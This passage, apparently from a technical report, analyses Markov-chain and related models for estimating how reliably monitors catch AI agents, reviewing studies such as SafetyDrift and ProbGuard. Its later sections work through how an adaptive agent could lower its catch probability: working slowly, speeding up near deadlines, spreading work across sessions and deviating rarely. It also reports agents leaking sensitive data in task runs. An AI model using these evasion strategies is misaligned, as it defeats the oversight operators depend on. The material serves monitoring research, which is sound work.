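$$\mathrm{AIC}=2\times(\text{number of parameters})-2\times(\text{log-likelihood})$$

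The model with the lower value is preferred. Here the second-order chain's two extra parameters add 4 points, but its better fit lowers the value by 13.2, so it ends up 9.2 points below the first-order chain.

Splitting execution into "first step" and "later steps" repairs the model. The catch probability is still 73.3%, as it must be with these counts. But the estimated chance of harm within the first two steps of a run falls from 4.0% to 1.0%, which matters to an operator considering very short sessions.

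A second-order comparison adds only the previous state, so it can miss a mixture of quiet and noisy runs. After a run's first step in preparation, the previous state is always preparation, whichever kind of run it is. To detect the mixture, the evaluators would have to compare early and late steps within the stage.

### TraceToChain's audit

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines an order comparison with a timing test in an automated tool called TraceToChain. The tool forms its states by clustering similar steps and picks the number of clusters that gives the clearest separation. It then counts the transitions, applies both tests, and accepts the chain only if it passes both.

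One test uses AIC to compare a first-order chain with a second-order one. The other, a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain uses it to compare the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution the fitted chain predicts.

The paper tries the tests on artificial data with a known answer. The combined test accepted all 30 sets of 300 runs from a first-order chain with five states. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the timing test by itself rejected none, while AIC rejected all 15 by margins of 1,310 to 1,540 points.

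The timing test failed because it doesn't check the order in which runs visit the states, and two processes can visit them in quite different orders but finish in the same number of steps. The test also uses only the runs that end in success, so it can't show whether the chain predicts the wrong share of successes. To test a chain that models whether detection or harm comes first, evaluators would need to compare the predicted and observed shares of both endings at several time limits.

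AIC has the opposite weakness when data are scarce. The second-order version of the earlier chain with 12 transient states has up to 1,872 free probabilities instead of 156. The extra probabilities add 3,432 points to its AIC penalty, so with only 280 observed steps, AIC will favor the first-order chain almost regardless of how the agents behave.

The paper then tests TraceToChain's predictions on held-out data. For each of seven agent frameworks, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, it generates 400 runs from an artificial chain, adds noise to the features of each step, and leaves about 5% of the runs unfinished. TraceToChain fits a chain to half of the runs and predicts the probability of success by each step up to the 50th. All seven chains passed. The largest gap between prediction and outcome in the other half was at most 5.3 percentage points for any framework, with a median of 4.8 points across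 the seven.

This is good evidence that the tool can recover a Markov chain from noisy records when there is one. But every run came from a chain, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results are not evidence that real agents are Markov. Despite the framework names, no agent built with ReAct or AutoGPT produced these runs. The public records that inspired the chains lack the step-by-step detail the tool needs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* also includes an order test.

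When a chain fails, the paper recommends dividing the runs into more uniform groups, choosing better features or moving to a semi-Markov or hidden Markov model. It also recommends publishing the features, the number of states and both test results with every estimate. This would let readers see, for example, that a chain had passed only the timing test.

### Are the hazards of language models constant?

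The best-known case for a constant hazard is Ord's (2025) *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, which is close to the observed 15 given the noise in the data. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

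Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after another researcher fitted *Weibull distributions* to METR's data. In a Weibull distribution, the hazard changes as a power of time, and a shape parameter below 1 means that the hazard falls over time. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable.

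Neither fit shows what happens within a task, because each task in the data has only one length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a falling curve of this kind is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard inside every task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation with a constant hazard in each task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes instead that a task's length acts like a chess player's rating, with longer tasks being stronger opponents. On this view, the success curve need not describe an agent failing over time.

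Repeated runs of the same tasks can get around this problem, as they did with the quiet and noisy scripts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reanalyses METR's data this way and finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in its main analyses. For some of the strongest models, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. But in the newer of two data releases, that result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that humans had actually been timed on.

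The reanalysis also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. An experiment in the same paper shows that this can be false. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on 48 steps when they were the first half of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task.

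Short tests may not predict how well monitoring works in long sessions. If agents make more mistakes early in a long task than at the same point in a short one, they may also take different risks there or leave different traces for the monitor. Evaluators can check by running a short and a long version of the same attack scenario and comparing the two at the same step.

The calculation experiment also gives direct evidence of a rising hazard, meaning a rising error rate per step. If the hazard is constant or falling, the chance of getting through 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of getting through the first 24. In the first experiment, success over 48 steps was on average about 50 percentage points below that minimum, so the hazard must have risen in the second half for at least some tasks.

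In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) took questions that nine language models had answered correctly and pushed back up to eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. Across 36,951 turns, they recorded when each model first gave an inconsistent answer. An abrupt change from one message to the next made this much more likely, and the size of the effect varied from turn to turn (p = 0.032 in one statistical model and 0.021 in another). A single fixed transition probability would miss this variation. But the study doesn't give the hazard at each turn, so it is unclear how much the overall rate changes.

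Li and colleagues also found that models were less likely to fail in conversations that had already drifted a long way, and suggested that the models adapt. Selection could produce the same result, because a model that has kept its answer through several large shifts was probably hard to sway on that question from the start.

The clearest spike at the start of a run comes from Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take one marshmallow now or wait 20 steps for two. The agent gave in during 14,025 of 84,540 runs (16.6%). It gave in at the first step in about 6.2% of runs, and after that the average was below 1% per step. If the rate had been constant with the same total, the agent would have given in at the first step in about 0.9% of runs.

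This pooled curve mixes very different agents. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks. The prompts also mattered, with the odds of giving in at a given step 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Even a single model's curve therefore combines conditions with very different risks. Bogdanov and colleagues also showed the agents the step number, which lets an agent behave differently near the end even if it has no memory of its own.

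None of these studies measures detection or harm, and some of the models are old. But they found rising, falling, flat and two-peaked hazards in fairly simple tasks, so it is unwise to assume a constant rate without checking.

### What a passed test supports

With too few runs, data can pass the test even when the Markov assumption is false. In the example of the quiet and noisy scripts, evaluators might compare catches in the first three steps of preparation with catches in the later ones. In 60 runs, they should expect about 12 catches in 132 early steps and 5 in 84 later ones. They would get a statistically significant difference only about one time in six, and would need roughly 500 runs to get one four times out of five.

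With thousands of runs the problem reverses, and the tests will reject a chain over departures too small to matter. Evaluators can learn more by also fitting the richer model and checking how much the catch probability changes. If splitting a stage or separating the scripts changes it by half a percentage point at every time limit of interest, the simple chain is good enough for estimating it. If the change is ten points, the evaluators should report the richer model's estimate, or both estimates.

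Even a strong pass applies only to runs with the same kinds of agent, task, monitor and aim as those in the sample. This is true even if agents don't deliberately adapt to the monitoring. Suppose every agent in the red team was told to copy a database, and the chain passes every test. An agent that wants to weaken the monitor's own code could go through the same two stages, preparation and execution, with very different odds in each. Evaluators couldn't estimate those odds from any number of database runs, so they would have to run new tests with the other aim.

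## What published Markov models of AI agents have found

Researchers have so far used Markov chains mainly to forecast when an AI agent will break a safety rule. Their chains have an end state for a violation but none for the agent being caught. The monitor sits outside the chain. At each step it looks up the risk of a violation from the agent's current state and raises an alarm if that risk is too high. The results show how well a fitted chain can warn of a violation, but they don't give the probability that a monitor catches the agent.

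### Describing the risk a run has built up

In March 2026, Dhodapkar and Pishori published a study of 357 runs in which Claude Sonnet worked on 40 simulated tasks, ten each in data handling, communication, system administration and debugging. They looked for violations that build up from harmless-looking steps. For example, an agent asked to share a summary of customer feedback might read the customers' records, save them to a working file and then email them to an outside address along with the summary.

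To follow this build-up, the state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run counts as violated once the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, such as sending an email. These are the estimated probabilities of moving between levels in one step:

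| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first published as Pro2Guard in August 2025, builds its states from yes-or-no statements about the world. For a household robot, two statements are "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of answers is a state, and the unsafe state is the one in which both statements are true. The designers list the combinations and moves between states that make no sense, and smoothing leaves their probabilities at zero.

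A model checker, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formal requirement, then computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the current one. Calculating this probability with the fundamental matrix gives the same result. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the monitor can halt the agent, ask the user, or prompt the agent to reconsider.

### Why every run seems to end in a violation

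Dhodapkar and Pishori report that an unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety with probability 1, whatever its current risk level. This follows from the chain's design, in which a violation is the only end state. The result would be the same even if the chance of a violation were one in a million per step.

Of the 357 runs, 171 ended without a violation, but the chain has no end state for a finished task. With such a state, a chain fitted to all the runs would give a long-run violation probability of 52%, the share of runs that had a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and they base their monitor on the risk over a limited number of steps.

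Surprisingly, the risk over five steps is higher from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%). The study attributes this to pooling the task categories. Mild steps come disproportionately from communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical steps come from all four categories.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in communication tasks the chance of a violation per step is 30% from mild and 40% from critical, and that in all other tasks it is 0.5% from mild and 1% from critical. Critical is more dangerous in both groups. But if communication tasks account for 40% of the mild steps and only 15% of the critical ones, the pooled chances are 12% from mild and 7% from critical, close to those in the table.

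When each task category has its own chain, the chance of a violation within five steps differs much more between categories than between starting levels. In communication tasks, it is 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In data handling, it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and debugging, it is below 5% from every level.

### A rule that knows only the type of task

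The monitor in the same study uses these separate chains, so it needs the task's category as an input. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs held out from the fitting. It raised an alarm in 36 of the 38 runs with a violation (94.7%) and in 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, judging each step by itself, detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. A keyword filter did worse on both counts.

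The counts for all 357 runs suggest a much simpler monitor:

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

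The match is probably even closer on the test runs. These are a fifth of the total, chosen to keep the same mix of categories and outcomes, so they should include about 20 communication runs and 16 data-handling runs with violations, plus 4 safe data-handling runs. If so, the simple rule would also catch 36 of 38 violations and flag 4 of 34 safe runs. The headline figures don't show that the chain adds anything to knowing the type of task.

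The simple rule raises its alarm before the agent has done anything, so operators would have to supervise every communication and data-handling task from the start. The chain-based monitor waits until the run reaches the mild risk level, which lets the agent do some of its work first. Operators could get the same timing by flagging communication and data-handling runs when they reach that level, which requires the risk levels but not the transition probabilities.

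Data handling is the best test because it is the only category with a substantial number of both outcomes. If a chain could separate the 20 safe runs from the other 80, it would add information about the individual run.

The comparison with Claude Haiku is also limited because Haiku had to decide whether the current action was a violation, while the monitor forecast whether one was coming. The monitor also knew the category. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after reading sensitive files can count as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive from it. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. A judge that correctly found the email harmless could also be marked wrong.

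### Does more memory help?

A chi-squared test rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one (p < 0.001). A first-order chain, which makes that assumption, predicted the next level correctly in 75.3% of steps, compared with 81.6% for a second-order chain and 83.6% for a third-order chain. TraceToChain rejects chains that fail its order test, so it might well have rejected the first-order chain.

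Dhodapkar and Pishori reply that the extra memory makes no practical difference. They built a second-order version of the monitor, and it again detected 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms. This supports using the simpler chain for these alarms, but it doesn't show that the first-order probabilities are accurate enough for other uses, such as estimating how long responders have. If the alarms depend mostly on the type of task, more memory would not change them much even if those probabilities were badly wrong.

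Accuracy at predicting the next level is also a poor measure of a chain's value. In the pooled table, the most likely next level is always the current one, so a chain that picks the most likely level never predicts a change. A less detailed state description can also raise accuracy because there is less to predict. In the study, dropping data exposure from the state raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.9%, but a monitor without that information could not tell a leak of customer records from a leak of public data.

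### The cost of halting risky runs

Acting on a forecast of harm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented outweighs the work lost by intervening. *ProbGuard* measures both by letting the monitor intervene in simulated household tasks. It compares the results with those of AgentSpec, an earlier tool that enforces hand-written safety rules.

The last column of the table below adds a baseline calculated from the paper's figures. It shows the share of tasks agents would complete if operators stopped randomly chosen runs at the start, just often enough to reach the same rate of unsafe runs.

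| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed with random halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% | 28.9% |
| Chain, halt above 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Chain, halt above 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
| Chain, halt above 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
| Chain, prompt to reconsider above 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% | 20.6% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but the agents complete fewer than one in five of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. At the 50% and 70% thresholds, AgentSpec's rules leave fewer unsafe runs than the chain does and let the agents complete more tasks. Prompting the agent to reconsider is the most attractive use of the chain. It leaves fewer unsafe runs than the rules do, but lowers task completion by about 12 percentage points.

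The chain beats random halting at every threshold, so its forecasts contain some information. Some of that may again be information about the task, because the researchers fit a separate chain to each task and environment. Using separate chains also means that operators need recordings of a task before they can monitor it.

In the driving tests in the first version of the paper, a monitor with a 30% risk threshold predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. With a 70% threshold, it predicted the violation in only one. The tests covered only dangerous scenarios, so they don't measure how often the monitor would interrupt safe driving.

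A later version, from October 2026, also reports false alarms. In this version, the monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 there are no false alarms, and the longest warning is 15.84 seconds. At 0.5 the monitor flags 75% of the safe runs, and at 0.7 it flags all of them. The 38.66-second warning comes from the 0.7 threshold, which corresponds to a 30% risk.

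In one scenario from the first version, a car turns left across oncoming traffic. The chain's estimated risk of a collision was 47% when the road was clear and the car was nearly stationary, 42% when the road was clear and the car was moving, and 57% when an oncoming vehicle had right of way. All three are above 30%, so the alarm would sound in any of these situations.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

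*ProbGuard* also includes a rule for when there is enough data to trust the chain. The aim is an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the estimated risk, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. In the first version, the number of recorded visits $n$ to each of the chain's $m$ states had to satisfy

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(\left|\frac12-p\right|-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right]$$

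Here $p$ is the share of those visits followed by a particular move. The condition must hold for every move, and it is usually hardest to satisfy for the move whose share is closest to one half.

In the paper's example, the chain has ten states, the permitted error is five percentage points, and the required confidence is 99%. Agents have visited one of the states 400 times, and the most common next move from it occurs 20% of the time. The formula requires 1,087 visits to that state, so the researchers would have to collect more data. Every other state would also have to meet its own requirement.

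But this formula limits the error in each transition probability, and a chain can magnify small errors. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of being caught, a 1% chance of doing harm and a 98% chance of carrying on. The probability that it is caught before it does harm is 50%. If the true chances at each step are 1.5% for a catch and 0.5% for harm, that probability is 75%, so two errors of half a percentage point produce an error of 25 points.

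The later version corrects for this with a *conditioning number*, which bounds how much the chain can magnify such errors. The rule requires more data for chains that can magnify them more. For the household agents, the revised rule requires between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs, but the researchers used 30. The measured reductions in unsafe runs are still valid, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains that produced them.

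Even with enough runs, the theorem covers only errors from limited data. It assumes that the agent's behavior is a Markov chain on the chosen states, and the later version acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

### Bounds that hold for any correlation

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) instead compute the highest risk consistent with what is known. They don't use a Markov chain, but trace how sensitive data could pass from file to file through an agent's commands, using the failure rates of the tools involved.

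In one example, an agent removes sensitive material from one file, combines the result with a second file and sends everything to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 90%, the removal tool fails with probability 10%, and the second file is sensitive with probability 20%. If these events are independent, the first file leaks sensitive material with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the overall chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20, or 27.2%.

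The worst case is 30%. The tool might fail only on sensitive files, so that the first file causes a leak 10% of the time, and the second file might be harmless on exactly those occasions. The two files then never both cause a leak, so their probabilities add.

The difference can be much larger when safety depends on several checks. Suppose a monitor reviews two actions in a harmful run and misses each with probability 20%. If the misses are independent, it misses both 4% of the time. But the misses may occur together if the monitor doesn't recognize the agent's method, and it could then miss both as often as 20% of the time. A Markov chain whose states don't record the agent's method would multiply the two probabilities and get 4%.

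Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that their computed risk is never below the true worst case, whatever the correlations. The theorem assumes that the tools' failure rates are valid and that attackers cannot influence them. The second assumption is strong, because attackers have an incentive to look for inputs that make a detector fail.

They measured how tight the bound is and how fast it can be computed, not how often data would really leak. They used 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 agent runs from existing benchmarks, with randomly generated probabilities for the detectors and tools, and left out cases too complex for an exact calculation. With a 20% risk limit on the shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the cases whose worst-case risk was over the limit. The new method missed none, as the theorem guarantees, and at most 2% of the actions it blocked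 on these two benchmarks were within the limit. It took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case on average.

The method's main weakness is that its bound can climb to 100% in long runs, even if each individual risk is small. This can happen when an agent combines many files and the correlations are unknown. A monitor that relied on the bound would then have to block everything.

### Theorems that assume most of the difficulty

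*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), published in November, proposes a system that would estimate and limit an AI system's risk throughout its working life. The proposed system treats the risks from the AI system's data, hardware and model as hidden states and infers them from its behavior, much as a hidden Markov model would. It can respond by restricting any of the three. The paper states 28 theorems, but its outline includes only an illustrative example and no experiment, so its results follow mathematically from its assumptions and are not findings about AI systems.

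One theorem gives conditions for keeping all three risks within their budgets over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the operators want a 95% chance of this over 100 steps. With three risks at each step, there are 300 opportunities to exceed a budget. If the permitted 5% chance of failure is divided equally among them, the estimated chance of each has to stay below 1 in 6,000, minus an allowance for errors in the estimates. The short proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

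A probability of 1 in 6,000 is hard to verify. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 18,000 independent trials without a violation to support a single estimate that small. The theorem also requires that some permitted intervention can reduce the risk to that level.

Another theorem gives conditions under which the estimated risks converge on the true ones. One condition is that the system's estimate of the hidden state converges on the true hidden state, so the theorem assumes most of what evaluators would want to find out. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that such conditions are strong and say that exact convergence should be a target for validation. Their theorems are therefore most useful as a list of what evaluators would have to test before relying on such a system.

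### Accidents are easier to forecast than attacks

The agents in the *SafetyDrift* and *ProbGuard* experiments did not try to hide what they did wrong. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded violations that were side effects of ordinary work. The hazards in *ProbGuard* are metal in microwaves, broken traffic laws and collisions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for malicious users and for instructions hidden in the data, but only if these leave the failure rates unchanged.

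Past runs of a task are a reasonable guide to accidents in the next run, because an agent that causes harm by accident has no reason to behave differently when the monitor's threshold changes. An agent with a harmful aim may adapt to the threshold, and even if it doesn't, its transition probabilities can be very different from those of an honest agent doing the same task. In the SafetyDrift data, the estimated risk in debugging tasks is below 5% at every level because only 2 of 67 honest runs ended in a violation. If an agent on a debugging task set out to steal data, its estimated risk would stay below 5% until the theft, so a monitor with a threshold above 5% would not flag it beforehand.

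Records of honest runs can show how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work, but not the transition probabilities for a harmful run. In the SafetyDrift study, all 100 communication runs met the definition of a violation, although nobody had asked the agent to do harm. A monitor for deliberate data theft that used the same definition would have flagged all 100 runs as theft.

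## When the agent adapts to the monitoring

Red-team data are a better guide to attacks than records of honest runs because they come from an agent that is trying to do harm. But the transition probabilities still depend on the agent's strategy. Under the same monitor, a red team that copies a whole database at once will produce a different chain from one that takes a few records a day. An agent that can guess how the monitoring works may choose between these strategies, or switch partway through a run. The measured probabilities describe the strategy one red team used, and such an agent has no reason to follow it.

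Passing the tests of the Markov property doesn't help here, since a pass applies only to runs like those in the sample.

### Letting the agent choose

A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which a decision maker chooses, in each state, among several sets of transition probabilities. Here the agent is the decision maker and the monitoring stays fixed. (If the operators also adapt, the problem becomes a game.) Evaluators can then compute the lowest catch probability the agent could achieve.

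Suppose the agent in the two-stage example can also work slowly in either stage. The fast options have the same probabilities as before, and the slow ones are invented:

| Stage and option | Stays | Moves to execution | Stopped in time | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, fast | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Preparation, slow | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Execution, fast | 0.50 | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |
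| Execution, slow | 0.90 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Working slowly cuts the agent's progress per step to a quarter, but the chance of a catch per step to a tenth in preparation and a sixth in execution. A slow agent gets through preparation with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3, and through execution with probability 1/2 instead of 2/5. If it works slowly in both stages, it does harm with probability 5/6 × 1/2, or 41.7%, and the catch probability falls from 73.3% to 58.3%. If it slows down in either stage alone, the catch probability is 66.7%.

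With two stages and two options, there are only four fixed strategies to compare. The earlier chain with 12 transient states would have 4,096, so larger models need a method that doesn't list them. Let $h_i$ be the highest probability of harm that the agent can achieve from state $i$. It has to satisfy

$$h_i=\max_a\Big[r_i(a)+\sum_j p_{ij}(a)\,h_j\Big]$$

where $r_i(a)$ is the chance that option $a$ leads to harm at the next step and $p_{ij}(a)$ is the chance that it leads to transient state $j$. *Value iteration* solves this by starting with every $h_i$ at zero and applying the right-hand side again and again until the numbers stop changing.

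A *linear program* gives the same answer in a single calculation. It finds the smallest numbers $h_i$ that are at least as large as the expression in brackets for every option. In the example, the fast option in execution requires $h_E\ge 0.20+0.50\,h_E$, so $h_E$ must be at least 0.4. The slow option requires $h_E\ge 0.05+0.90\,h_E$, so $h_E$ must be at least 0.5. The smallest value that meets both conditions is 0.5. For preparation, the conditions are $h_P\ge\tfrac23 h_E$ and $h_P\ge\tfrac56 h_E$, so $h_P$ is 5/6 of 0.5, or 41.7%.

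Maximizing the probability of harm is a safer way to find the worst case than minimizing the probability of a catch. If the agent can stay idle forever without attracting attention, it can reduce the catch probability to zero without doing any harm. In the example, the two calculations agree because every run ends in either a catch or harm.

### Better detection of the wrong route

A monitor can get much better at catching the red team without getting any better at catching an agent that adapts. If the developers double the detection rate for fast work in both stages, the catch probability from a chain fitted to the fast red team rises from 73.3% to 87.5%. The worst-case catch probability stays at 58.3%, because the agent that adapts already works slowly.

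Improving the monitor against slow execution raises the worst-case catch probability, but by less than it would if the agent didn't adapt. Doubling the chance of catching slow execution from 0.05 to 0.10 per step would raise the catch probability to 72.2% if the agent kept working slowly. But fast execution is now the better choice for the agent, and switching to it limits the catch probability to 66.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 14.

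### What time limits do

Working slowly helps the agent only if it has enough time. After five steps, an agent that always works slowly has done harm in 2.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% for one that always works fast. The table below shows both strategies at higher step limits, along with the highest probability of harm that any mixture of the listed options can reach. Value iteration produces the last column as a by-product, since its result after $n$ rounds is the worst case for an agent with $n$ steps.

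| Steps allowed | Harm, always fast | Harm, always slow | Harm, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 2.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 7.4% | 25.8% |
| 20 | 26.6% | 19.0% | 31.9% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 37.3% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 26.7% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| No limit | 26.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

When a session is limited to five steps, the agent gains nothing by working slowly. Its best plan is the fast one the red team already tested, so the red team's figure for harm is also the worst case. With a 20-step limit, the agent can do more harm by starting slowly and speeding up as the deadline approaches. In preparation it hurries once it has fewer than 15 steps left, and in execution once it has fewer than five. To follow this plan, the agent has to know the deadline, or it may hurry too early or too late.

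As before, a time limit protects the operators only if they also wipe whatever the agent has set up. Otherwise the agent can spread the slow route, which takes 25 steps on average, over several sessions.

Limits on test length, however, hide the slow route from the evaluators. Suppose a second red team always works slowly, and the evaluators stop every test after five steps. About 91% of its runs would end without an outcome. If the evaluators counted those runs as successes for the monitor, they would report a catch probability of 98%. If they dropped them, they would get 75.5%, almost the same as the 76.0% they would get for the fast team this way, although the two teams' true catch probabilities differ by 15 percentage points.

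### What the worst case leaves out

The 58.3% is a lower bound on the catch probability only if the agent is restricted to the listed options. Suppose the agent could also execute even more slowly, with a 1% chance of being caught and a 2% chance of doing harm at each step. Two thirds of the runs that reach execution would then end in harm, and the catch probability would drop to 44.4%. Adding an option can never raise the bound, so a bound from a short list is likely to be too high.

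In another respect the bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and always picks the best option. A real agent may have only a vague idea of how often reviewers read the logs, and may give itself away trying to find out. It may also work fast when working slowly would be better for it. Evaluators usually can't tell which of the two errors is larger, so they should publish the list of options with the bound.

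### Intervals in place of fixed rates

Even for the listed options, evaluators know each transition probability only to within a margin of error. In an *interval Markov chain*, each probability is given as a range, and the worst case is the highest probability of harm that any permitted set of values produces. The mathematics is the same as before, with the permitted values replacing the agent's options.

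In the data from 60 red-team runs, the 95% intervals for the per-step rates during preparation were about 7% to 15% for a catch and 15% to 26% for moving on to execution. During execution, they were about 21% to 40% for a catch and 13% to 30% for harm. If all four rates take the values that are worst for the operators, the catch probability is 53.7%. If they all take the best values, it is 87.7%. The ordinary statistical interval for the catch probability was narrower, from about 62% to 83%, because chance is unlikely to push all four estimates in the same direction. An interval chain doesn't rely on that, so its range is wider, but the range is guaranteed to contain the true catch probability whenever each true rate lies within its interval.

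Slow options are harder to measure because they produce few events. In 200 steps of slow preparation, evaluators should expect about two catches, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.6% for the chance of a catch per step. Even if they knew exactly how often the agent moves on from preparation, the share of slow agents caught during it could be anywhere from 2% to 42%. The options that determine the worst case are therefore likely to have the least data.

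Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build monitors on this idea for autonomous machines. They use a hidden Markov model with intervals for its transition probabilities. The monitor receives only noisy sensor readings, and at each moment it computes the highest accident risk consistent with the readings and the intervals. It does this by turning the interval model into a Markov decision process.

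The intervals start out covering nearly everything from 0 to 1 and narrow as simulated runs come in. Untargeted runs narrow them mainly for states that the system visits often. So Skurka and colleagues look for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart, and collect more runs from the states around them. In one of their tests, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds of the states. The same approach would suit red-team testing, where every run is expensive.

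These monitors were compared with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. In a test with two robots, the point-estimate model underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. But in a test designed to include situations that the training runs rarely reached, the point-estimate model sometimes rated a high risk as low, because it had learned the probabilities for those situations from a handful of samples.

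The interval model also underestimated the risk in one test, a game of snakes and ladders in which the learner could not see some of the relevant variables. The intervals are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities only if the model has the right set of states, and they don't correct for a missing state. On the largest problem the researchers could finish, a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway, every method gave risk estimates far from the ideal.

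None of these systems was trying to defeat its monitor. If an agent is trying to, collecting more runs from the same red team can make the estimate worse, because the intervals shrink around that team's strategy and the calculated worst case keeps improving. The learning method of Skurka and colleagues gives extra weight to new data that contradict the current interval, so it can follow a change in behavior, but only after someone has recorded the change.

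### How long a small deviation can go unnoticed

The slow options in the example have invented detection rates. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how detection time depends on how far an agent departs from its expected behavior. The monitor in the paper has the probability of each action for an agent that follows its instructions. For every action it observes, it divides the action's probability under a suspected deviation by its probability under normal behavior, and it multiplies these ratios together as the run goes on. It raises an alarm when the product reaches a threshold $b$.

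With one agent under observation, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/b$, however long the monitoring lasts. That is what "anytime" refers to. If the agent does deviate, the mean time to an alarm satisfies

$$\text{mean detection time}\le\frac{\log b+C}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $C$ is the largest amount, in absolute value, by which a single action can change the logarithm of the product. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which each action of the deviating agent raises that logarithm. If the agent deviates in only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its actions, the divergence shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^2$. An agent that deviates half as often can therefore take about four times as long to detect. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a soccer game and a chase on a grid, even when the chase monitor was not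 given the size of the deviation and had to average over several candidate sizes.

This is bad news for the operators because harm usually slows down by less. Suppose an honest agent reads a sensitive file in 10% of its steps, and the operators accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, so that $b$ is 100. The bound then gives these detection times for agents that read more:

| Steps that read a sensitive file | Bound on mean detection time | Extra files read by then |
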